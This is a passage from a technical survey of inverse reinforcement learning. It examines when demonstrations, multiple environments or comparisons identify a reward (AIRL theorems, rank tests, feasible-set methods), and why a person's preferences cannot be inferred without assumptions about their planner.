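The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h the potential. The discriminator still uses f, and the training loop stays the same. After training, an engineer can discard h and train a new agent on g. Because g takes only the current state as input, it cannot encode which states actions led to in the original environment.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to a true reward and a set of transition rules if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every rule in the set. They give two theorems about such rewards.

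Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment satisfies a decomposability condition. Under these assumptions, if IRL finds a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior, that reward is disentangled for all transition rules. The proof is meant to show that this reward equals the true reward up to a constant. Theorem 5.2 is a kind of converse. It states that a reward disentangled for all transition rules can depend only on the state.

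The decomposability condition holds if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

The three-state example does not meet this condition. S can lead to A or B, so A and B are linked, but no state can lead both to S and to A or B. A state-only reward of 10 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B therefore explains the expert just as well as the true values of 0, 1 and −1, because a round trip still earns 1 through A and −1 through B. This reward still produces the right behaviour after the swap. But if the new environment also lets the agent stay in S, the agent will stay there forever to collect 10 per step, although the true reward for doing so is zero. An expert who could have stayed in S but usually left would have ruled this reward out. Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the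 agent can stay put in every state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

Fu and colleagues state Theorem 5.2 for rewards that may depend on the state, action and next state, but it holds only for rewards that don't depend on the next state. This narrower version holds because, in an environment where every action in a state has the same outcome, a state-only true reward makes the agent indifferent between actions. A disentangled reward must do the same, so it cannot depend on the action. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is a counterexample to the broader claim. It depends on the next state, but Ng and colleagues had already shown that such shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. AIRL's own f has this form, so if g is correct, f transfers equally well, provided that the new agent evaluates it at the state it actually reaches. The proof of Theorem 5.2 consists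 of the three-state example, which shows only that one action-dependent reward fails.

### When each action has a certain outcome

For deterministic environments, AIRL's central claim holds. At the optimum, f equals the advantage, which for a state-only reward is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Write δ for the error g − r and Δ for the difference h − V. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γ Δ(s') = 0

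for every state s' that the agent can reach from s in one step. The first two terms depend only on s, so Δ must have the same value at all the states that can follow s. Links spread this equality through the whole environment, which makes Δ a constant c. The equation then gives δ = (1 − γ)c, so g differs from the true reward by the same amount in every state.

Kang proves this result and shows that it needs all four assumptions: a state-only reward, deterministic outcomes, links that cover every state, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Gleave and Toyer also state the result only for deterministic environments, and warn that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum in general.

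The condition on links is easy to violate. Kang mentions environments with few choices and environments that split into separate regions. Including a step counter in the state also violates the condition, because a state at step 5 and a state at step 6 can never follow the same state.

Cao and colleagues give an equivalent test for deterministic environments. The test concerns pairs made up of a group of current states and a group of next states, where the agent is in the first group exactly when its next state is in the second. If the only such pairs use all states or none, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant. In the three-state example, {S} and {A, B} also form such a pair, so the reward is ambiguous.

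### When outcomes are random

Fu and colleagues also state Theorem 5.1 for random transitions, where it fails. For example, suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability at each step, whichever of two buttons a person presses. Either colour can follow either colour, so the two states are linked and the condition holds. But the buttons have no effect, so a soft-optimal person presses each half the time, whichever colour she prefers, if any. Every state-only reward therefore explains her behaviour. If the lamp is rewired so that one button gives green and the other red, a reward for red and a reward for green lead to opposite choices.

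Two state-only rewards explain the same expert if they differ by a shaping term whose potential has the same *average* over next states for every action. The proof wrongly concludes from this that the potential must be the same at every possible next state, which follows only when each action has a single outcome. Cao and colleagues noticed this gap, writing that the original condition does not make the role of actions precise and is too weak on some readings.

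The same problem can arise when actions do matter. Suppose a tourist can stay at a hotel or take a mystery tour, which goes to a lake or a ruin with equal probability and then returns. The tourist can be at any of the three places one step after being at the hotel, so all three are linked. How often the tourist takes the tour depends on the average reward of the two destinations. The tourist therefore behaves the same way whether the rewards for the lake and the ruin are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.

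AIRL would give a definite answer, but it could be wrong. At the exact optimum, f must equal log π(a|s) for every outcome of the tour. This value is the same whether the bus ends up at the lake or the ruin, so h must be equal at the two places, which means g must be too. AIRL would therefore assign both places the same reward, even if the tourist cares only about the ruin. An agent using that reward would have no reason to prefer the ruin if it could choose its destination.

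Kang gives the exact requirement. Behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if a constant is the only potential Φ for which

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')]

is the same for all actions in each state. At the hotel, this requires only that the average of Φ over the lake and the ruin equal its value at the hotel, so many other potentials qualify. A second tour that went to the lake three times out of four would add another equation and leave only the constants.

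Counting equations suggests that random environments are often favourable. With 16 states and 4 actions, the requirement gives three equations per state, or 48 in all, for 15 unknowns, which are the differences between the states' potentials. If the transition probabilities are unrelated, constant potentials will almost always be the only solution. Failures come from structure in the environment, such as actions with identical effects or states that offer no choice.

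Even then, AIRL may have trouble finding the reward. Its f contains the value of h at the one state that followed, while the advantage contains an average over all the states that could have followed. Kang explains that f may therefore be unable to equal the advantage in a random environment. A later variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues uses a learned model of the environment to replace h(s') with its estimated average. This lets f match the advantage, up to errors in the model, but the condition on Φ still applies, so the variant would still be unable to tell how the tourist feels about the lake.

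### The transfer experiments of 2018

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new agents on each learned reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice. The theorem for deterministic environments does not cover these environments, but the count of equations above explains why the reward could be recoverable.

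The two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going round a wall, on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In each changed environment, they trained a new policy on each recovered reward, except for GAIL, where they carried over the policy itself. The scores are mean returns under the true reward over five runs.

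| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, carried over | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward rewarded the agent for following its old path, which the wall now blocked, as expected from the error term in the three-state example. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Its score was 41% of that achieved by training on the true reward, while the other methods failed to move the ant forwards at all.

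The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative because both retrained a policy in the new environment, while GAIL's policy was not retrained. The whole-trajectory method failed even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states does not help unless training also works. Fu and colleagues also made AIRL's reward g a linear function, and this simplicity may have contributed to AIRL's success.

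### A defence of AIRL, and its weak points

Later studies often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the method by proposing a different condition on the environment and attributing the poor results to the algorithm that trains the policy.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that, as the discount factor approaches 1, AIRL can recover a state-only reward if and only if the matrix P − I has rank |S| − 1. Here P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix, |S| is the number of states, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Using random matrix theory, they argue that this condition holds with high probability in large environments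 whose transition probabilities are drawn at random, and they support this with simulations of 900 and 2,500 states.

The lamp example shows that the rank condition is not sufficient. Every entry of its P is ½, so the rows of P − I are (−½, ½) and (½, −½). The rank is therefore 1, which equals |S| − 1, but behaviour carries no information about the reward. The derivation averages over the expert's actions before considering the equations, which removes the comparison between actions that an observer needs to infer the reward.

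The condition is not necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the middle state leads to each of the three with probability one third and the agent can never leave the other two. P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so their condition fails. If the destination is random whatever the agent does, the reward is ambiguous. But if the agent picks among three certain destinations and chooses each equally often, the deterministic proof applies and behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. P is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether the agent's actions had any effect. The result about large random matrices may be correct, but it therefore cannot establish that rewards are recoverable.

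Their experiments with training algorithms are more persuasive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from data that its current policy has just collected, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus. Both papers recommend using PPO inside AIRL to learn the reward, then using SAC to train a new policy on that reward. The researchers tested this on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs, with five random seeds each. The combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five cases, whereas rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Rewards saved at several points late in training worked about equally well, so the success did not depend on stopping at a particular point.

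The two papers explain this result differently. The first attributes SAC's failure to its entropy bonus, which mixes the expert's action probabilities into the reward. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus with any algorithm, so SAC adds a second one. The follow-up attributes the failure to noise from reusing old data. PPO and SAC differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues tried an algorithm that reuses old data without an entropy bonus, but it ran into vanishing gradients during imitation.

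The choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain every failure, because Luo and colleagues used PPO and still found that AIRL transferred badly. They learned rewards for four simulated robots, then trained new policies under 20 gravity values drawn from roughly half to twice Earth's. After each policy update, they checked whether the learned and true rewards ranked the old and new policies the same way. With state-only AIRL, the rankings matched on 29% to 61% of updates, depending on the robot, which was often no better than chance.

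Their own method, DARL, agreed on 91% to 94%. Its discriminator receives encodings of the state and action that are trained to contain as little information about the next state as possible. DARL also averages the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training, because the discriminator tends to become less accurate on poor policies by the end. In one of their tests on the running robot Half-Cheetah, a GAIL discriminator from the end of training gave higher rewards to data from poor policies than to data from good ones.

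Changing one component at a time helps separate these two causes. Without the step that removes information about the next state, the method could still train a Half-Cheetah policy under normal gravity, but it learned nothing when gravity changed. This suggests that the learned reward depended on the original environment, as the theory predicts, and that forgetting was not the only problem. DARL has no theorem comparable to AIRL's deterministic result. Luo and colleagues also found it sensitive to how strongly they removed the information, because removing too little left traces of the environment in the reward and removing too much destroyed information that the reward needed.

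### Whether aims depend only on the state

Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict. In Fu and colleagues' own AIRL experiments on Half-Cheetah, with no change of environment, the state-action version scored 1,840 and the state-only version scored 892. Rewards for simulated robots usually include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, so a function of the state alone can't represent that penalty.

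Many human aims also depend on how an outcome is reached. A commuter may prefer cycling to driving although both end at the same office. Someone may want a job but refuse to lie to get it. Two surgeons with equally healthy patients may differ in how much risk they were willing to take. A preference for arriving somewhere is less of a problem, because in a task that never ends, a reward of r(s') for entering a state is equivalent to a reward of r(s)/γ for being in it, plus a shaping term that cancels in every environment. Preferences about how to get there can't be rewritten as rewards for being in a state in this way.

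One remedy is to include more information in the state. If the state records that the commuter arrived by bicycle, a preference for cycling becomes a preference about states. Skalse and colleagues note that one can always rewrite a reward on transitions as a reward on states by adding auxiliary states, but that an observer may have no data about the added ones.

A deeper problem is that enlarging the state can violate the decomposability condition. Suppose each new state records the previous place, the action taken there and the current place, so that a state-only reward can express any preference about transitions. The states that can follow a given state all share the same previous place, so two states with different previous places are never linked, and the condition fails. The states fall into separate groups, one for each previous place, and the potential can take a different constant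 value in each group. With ten original places there are ten free numbers, the same number that potential shaping left undetermined before the state was enlarged.

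## Evidence and assumptions that narrow the set of rewards

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates, but this stops working when the state has to record how the person got there. Other remedies add evidence, such as the same person's behaviour in a second environment, or make a different assumption, such as a known reward for one particular action. A learner who has neither can still look for behaviour that does reasonably well under every reward that fits the observed behaviour.

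### The same person in two environments

Suppose the buttons in the lamp example do work. The left one turns the lamp red, the right one turns it green, and a woman presses left 79% of the time. She may like red light, or she may find the left button easier to reach. An observer can find out by swapping the wires and watching which button she presses.

Let b be the extra reward for pressing left and ρ the extra reward for each step in red light. If she is soft-optimal with γ = 0.9, the logarithm of her ratio of left to right presses is b + 0.9ρ before the swap and b − 0.9ρ after it. Each wiring gives one equation in two unknowns, so both are needed to solve for b and ρ. If she presses left 38% of the time after the swap, the logarithm is 1.3 before the swap and −0.5 after it, so b = 0.4 and ρ = 1.

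The general principle is that a change to the reward escapes notice in both environments only if it is potential shaping in both. Such a change needs two potentials, Φ₁ and Φ₂, that satisfy

Φ₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[Φ₁(s')] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[Φ₂(s')]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over next states in each environment. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant. They prove that the behaviour of two soft-optimal agents with the same reward then determines that reward up to a constant.

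Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition, which is hard to check directly, into a test that a computer can run. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block has I − γ₁T¹_a on the left and I − γ₂T²_a on the right, where T¹_a and T²_a are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the full matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, the matrix has 40 rows and 20 columns, and its rank must be 19.

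The lamp has two states, so the rank must be 3, and the original and swapped wirings meet this requirement. The rank is only 2 for a pair of environments where the lamp ignores both buttons and turns red half the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. The woman's presses then depend only on the buttons in both environments, so her taste in colours can't be inferred from any number of presses.

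Observing two people with different discount factors in the same environment can also work. A less patient person with the same reward and γ = 0.5 would have a log-ratio of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 at the original lamp instead of 1.3, and the difference again gives ρ = 1. Rolland and colleagues show that this method succeeds in exactly those environments where one expert's behaviour would determine a state-only reward, so it can't reveal how the tourist on the mystery tour feels about the lake. The observer also has to know both discount factors.

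All of this assumes that the two agents have the same reward, which the data can partly test. With 10 states and 4 actions, two policies contain 60 independent numbers, while a reward has only 39 apart from the constant. If the agents had unrelated rewards, there would almost certainly be no single reward that fits both policies.

Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of the agent's actions or the rest of the state, such as the weather or customer demand. Let u be any function of the weather, and let Φ be the expected discounted sum of u from today onward. Then u equals Φ minus γ times the expected value of Φ tomorrow, so adding u to the reward is potential shaping wherever people can't affect the weather. A farmer's choices therefore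 never show how much the farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake. This doesn't affect predictions of what the farmer will plant, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the farmer would move to a sunnier country.

More generally, the ambiguity left by two environments is harmless in a third if it is also potential shaping there, and Rolland and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. They also show that writing the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features makes it easier to identify, because most shaping terms are not weighted sums of a few features. Even then, how far feedback narrows the set of possible rewards depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards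 than feedback in the other, so a reward learned only in the less informative world may fail in the more informative one.

### Nearly identical environments

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing it can mean little with finite data. Their example has two states and two actions, so it can also be described as a lamp with two colors and two buttons. The expert gets a reward of 1 whenever the light is green. In the first environment, the lamp is red at the next step with probability 0.75, whichever button the expert presses. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that pressing one of the buttons while the light is red raises it to 0.25 + β.

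Any β above zero passes the rank test. But at β = 0.05, the expert presses that button on 48.9% of red-light steps, and an expert with the reversed reward would press it on 51.1%. Separating these rates by three standard errors takes about 4,400 observed presses, so with less data a learner could easily return the true reward exactly reversed. Suppose a third lamp always turns from red to green, but turns from green to red only if the agent presses one particular button. An agent with the true reward presses that button on 34% of green-light steps, compared with 64% for an agent with the reversed reward.

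Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a linear space, and the principal angles between two such spaces measure how close they come to sharing a direction other than the constants. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the policy trained on it comes within ε of the best return under the true reward. A learned reward is ε-transferable to any environment if it explains two experts accurately enough and those experts acted in sufficiently different environments. One expert is enough if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. The ε is essential when data are finite, because exact transfer to every environment in some region, however small, requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

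An engineer who can change the environment should therefore choose the changes carefully. A robotics laboratory can alter the friction of an object in minutes, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick the environment for each new batch of demonstrations from a fixed list. The learner first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would add the most information about the parts that are still uncertain. For example, a lamp that ignored its buttons would add no information about colours.

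After n rounds, the largest loss from transferring the reward to any environment on the list is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the length of the list. Errors in a statistical estimate usually shrink only as 1/√n, but the loss shrinks faster because a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to its square. For environments not on the list, there may be a further error that more data cannot remove. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations the alternatives needed.

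The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature, which is hard to know when the expert is a person. Assuming the wrong temperature adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert appears under that temperature.

### An action whose reward is already known

Economists, who supply the missing numbers by assuming one action's reward in each state, often choose doing nothing or keeping the status quo as this reference action. If action a₀ has the known reward g(s), putting it into the formula for compatible rewards and rearranging gives

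V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s') | s, a₀]

This equation has exactly one solution. V(s) is the total reward an agent would collect by taking a₀ forever if the reward at each step were g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s). Once V is known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the corridor, the inferred reward depends heavily on g. With λ = 0.1, the agent in cell 2 waits on about 35% of steps. If waiting has a reward of 0, then V(2) = 1.04 and the inferred reward for entering G is 1. If waiting has a reward of −0.1, then V(2) = 0.04 and the inferred reward for entering G is 0. The first case is the agent that wants G, the second is the agent that dislikes waiting, and nothing in the corridor favours either value of g. The calculation also amplifies errors in the observed policy. An observer who estimates the waiting rate at 30% and assumes that waiting has a reward of 0 infers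 a reward of 1.17 for entering G, instead of 1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the method from fixing the reward of a single action to fixing the average reward under any chosen reference policy. V is then the value of following that policy. This helps when people rarely take the reference action, because its estimated probability is unreliable. If the average over all actions is set to zero, the observer doesn't need a natural "do nothing" option.

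The usual normalisation sets the reward for a reference action to zero in every state. This fixes one number per state, so it assumes more than choosing the zero point on a thermometer, which fixes a single number. If a doctor's reference action is to give no treatment, the normalisation implies that leaving a healthy patient alone and leaving a dying one alone are equally good in themselves. The doctor's concern for the dying patient then has to appear as a reward for treating.

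The normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies while the environment and discount factor stay the same. It does matter when the reward is used to predict behaviour after treatments become more effective, or to explain what the doctor cares about. An alternative is to measure g, if separate records contain patients' states and outcomes under the doctor's usual practice. The average outcome in each state can then serve as the average reward there. This replaces the arbitrary zero with the assumption that the recorded outcome is what the doctor was trying to improve.

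### Rewards that seldom change

The class of compatible rewards is especially large when the reward may change at every step of a fixed-length task. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest reward in this class. One criterion is sparsity, which means the reward switches as few times as possible. The other is low rank, which means the rewards at all steps are mixtures of as few features as possible, where the features are unknown.

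A constant reward shows up in behavior because the number of remaining steps shrinks. On her last press, the woman at the original lamp has no later steps in red light to anticipate, so her log-ratio is b = 0.4 and she presses left 60% of the time. On the press before that, her log-ratio is 1.3 and she presses left 79% of the time. The approaching end has the same effect as a change in her discount factor.

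Shehab and colleagues find the reward with the fewest switches by working backwards from the last step. They extend the current stretch for as long as one constant reward explains the behaviour, then start another. This procedure is exact and runs in polynomial time. To find a low-rank reward, they minimise a convex substitute for the rank, a standard approximation.

Sparsity alone does not identify the reward. If a constant reward explains a stretch of behaviour, so does the same reward after potential shaping with a fixed potential, provided that the value of the final state shifts too. The method fixes that value by assuming that nothing after the last step matters. Someone who wants the lamp to stay red after she leaves the room would break this assumption, and the observer would mistake part of her wish for a liking for the left button. People's tastes can also change gradually, and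 a reward that drifts slowly can look like a short series of constant ones.

### Asking for comparisons

An observer can show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching them act. In the usual model of the answers, called Boltzmann or Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring one piece to the other are proportional to the difference between their returns. Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer could learn about the reward from unlimited answers.

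| Comparisons | Changes to the reward that they cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-noisy, between fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann-noisy, between whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
| Error-free, between fragments | Always scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which are zero |
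| Error-free, between gambles on whole trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus scale |

Noisy comparisons of fragments narrow the set of rewards more than any demonstrations in a single environment. A fragment may be a single step, or even empty, with a return of zero. If an agent from the corridor compares entering G with the empty fragment, it picks G 73% of the time if entering G has a reward of 1, and half the time if its reward only penalizes waiting. Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less, because shaping terms cancel along them. But if the agent can start in either cell, comparing a run from cell 1 with a run from cell 2 shows which starting cell it prefers.

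Comparisons, like demonstrations, reveal more about the reward when the person sometimes makes mistakes. A judge who never errs prefers G to nothing every time, whether G is worth 1 or 100. A Boltzmann-noisy judge errs less often when the difference in reward is larger, so the error rate shows how large the difference is.

That advantage holds only if the model of the mistakes is right. Suppose a judge ranks three single steps A, B and C in that order but answers each comparison wrongly 10% of the time, however much the steps differ in reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise infers a reward difference of 2.2 between A and B and another 2.2 between B and C. The difference between A and C should then be 4.4, and the judge should misrank them only about 1% of the time, but the actual rate is still 10%. No reward fits all these answers, and the closest fit reflects the judge's carelessness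 as much as the judge's preferences.

Comparisons that only rank outcomes may not be enough to make good decisions. A driver might prefer a clear shortcut to the main road, and the main road to a blocked shortcut. If the shortcut is equally likely to be clear or blocked, the right choice depends on how much better or worse than the main road each outcome is. The ranking doesn't include this, but it can be inferred from choices between gambles.

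Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. Within one environment, most sources fail to distinguish similar sets of rewards, so adding a second environment may help more than adding a second type of data.

### Keeping the whole set

If no further evidence is available, one can keep every reward that fits the existing evidence. Researchers call these rewards the feasible set. Each new piece of evidence adds a constraint, so the feasible set for several pieces contains only the rewards that fit all of them.

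Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, learn from several imperfect demonstrators by finding where their sets of possible rewards overlap. Each demonstrator has a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best, and a reward stays in the set only if it respects every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator visits enough situations that nobody else visited and has a tight enough limit.

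They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under that reward. Going from 1 demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method that pooled all the data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The pooled method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most demonstrators did not take most of the shortcuts.

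But someone has to supply the limits, and the set still contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. To get a single reward, Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy, so a different baseline could lead to a different reward.

### The middle of the set

Most IRL algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the set's average reward, or centroid, instead. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, planning for the centroid alone gives the policy that loses the least return on average over the set.

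An average requires a bounded set, and the feasible set has no bounds. Letting each reward vary between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it favours some expert policies over others, because more of the allowed rewards explain them. They limit the values and advantages instead, which gives each policy the same volume of rewards. For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is then, up to scale and a constant,

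r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

AIRL's f approaches this reward, which Rawat and Rust call trivial. Like every other reward that explains a soft-optimal expert, it is good enough for planning in the original environment.

In a new environment, an agent trained on the centroid reward mostly repeats the expert's old actions. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a grid in which the arrow actions reversed direction, and found that their policy resembled one designed to replay the expert's actions. In Fu and colleagues' three-state example, the centroid would therefore fail after the swap, just as the shaped reward did. Averaging over the unknown V amounts to assuming that no state is better than another, which is often false.

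The tourist example shows that changing the bounds can change the guide's choice even when the tourist's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a new road lets the guide choose between the lake and the ruin, whose rewards average 1. If the lake's reward can be anywhere between 0 and 2, the centroid gives both places 1, and the guide has no reason to prefer either. If the lake's reward can be anywhere between −3 and 2, the centroid gives the lake −0.5 and the ruin 2.5, so the guide always picks the ruin.

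### Preparing for the worst

The guide could instead limit the largest possible loss. With the lake between 0 and 2, always choosing one place risks losing 2, while tossing a coin has an expected loss of at most 1, whatever the tourist wants. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) generalizes this by choosing the output whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest.

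Unlike the centroid, the rule gives an upper bound on the loss. If the true reward is in the set, the actual loss cannot exceed the worst case, so one can compute the worst case before acting and collect more evidence if it is too high. When the output is itself a reward, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. For example, if the tourist values one place at 2 and the other at 0, but the guide doesn't know which is which, the safest guess is a reward of 1 for each, even though the guide knows this is wrong.

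The worst case also depends on the bounds placed on the rewards. If the lake's reward is between −3 and 2, the guide should choose the ruin 80% of the time, for a worst expected loss of 1.6. Without bounds, every choice has an infinite worst-case loss. Computing the safest policy for a new environment is hard in general, and Lazzati and Metelli's efficient algorithm solves only the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. Planning for the worst case also gives full weight to rewards that nobody finds plausible, so it can give up a lot of likely benefit to guard against a very unlikely taste.

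In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li apply the idea to neural networks with a method called PAGAR. The candidate rewards are those under which the best policy beats the demonstrations by at most a chosen margin. PAGAR trains two policies. The protagonist is the policy it eventually returns, and the antagonist shows how well an agent could do under the current reward. The method searches the candidates for the reward under which the antagonist outperforms the protagonist most, trains the protagonist to close that gap, and repeats. In the paper's experiments, PAGAR did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and in changed environments.

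Zhou and Li's guarantee concerns acceptable behaviour, not the true reward. A reward is aligned if it ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. The protagonist policy is acceptable if the candidate rewards include an aligned one, if aligned candidates separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones by a wide enough margin, and if some policy close to the demonstrations does well under all the candidates. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to hold more often in tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as reaching a goal without hitting anything.

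The margin determines how cautious the result is. With the smallest margin, only the rewards that ordinary IRL would choose remain. With a very large one, no policy can do well under all the candidates. Because it is usually impossible to tell which candidates are aligned, Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on the training results. PAGAR returns a policy that hedges between candidate rewards, so it can succeed at the task without relying on any one explanation of why the expert performed it.

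## From a recovered reward to what a person wants

A machine that hedges between candidate rewards can do a task well without settling why the person did it. Anyone who asks what the person wants has to settle that question, and the argument needs four premises:

1. The person's actions come from a reward through a behavioural model that the observer knows.
2. Given that model, the data determine the reward up to a class of rewards that all fit.
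3. Every reward in the class gives the same answer to the question asked.
4. The reward that explains the actions is what the person intends or values.

If all four premises hold, an answer computed from any recovered reward is true of the person. Research on potential shaping, second environments and feasible sets concerns premises 2 and 3, and mostly assumes the behavioural model is correct. With people, most of the doubt is about premises 1 and 4.

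### Any reward fits if the planner is unknown

Every January, a woman buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. This example is adapted from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025). Most people would say she wants to get fit but gives too much weight to the immediate effort.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what entitles an observer to say this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help.

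Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, so only assumptions about the planner can narrow the class in premise 2.

The table lists five pairs that explain the woman's behaviour equally well. The negative of a planner, −p, treats a reward R as p would treat −R.

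| Planner | Reward | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| p, which overweights immediate effort | R, in which fitness is good and effort bad | She wants to get fit and gives in to reluctance |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most dislikes |
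| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
| −p | −R | She wants to be unfit and plans for the opposite |

Watching someone in a second environment can show whether they like red light or the left button, but it can't distinguish p with R from −p with −R. The minus signs cancel in every environment, so both pairs always produce the same actions.

A machine that acts on her behalf could incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall under some reward is at least half of the largest shortfall possible. The tourist's guide was in the same position and could at best halve the worst loss, by tossing a coin.

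### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether preferring simplicity would work here. They measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Running p on R gives the policy, so a few extra lines turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for π.
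2. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does and adding the greedy planner.
3. If those extra lines have total length c, then K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair, including the simplest.

The greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs are therefore all within c of the simplest explanation. The pair −p and −R differs from the pair p and R only by two negations, so the complexities of these two pairs are also within c of each other. This means a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

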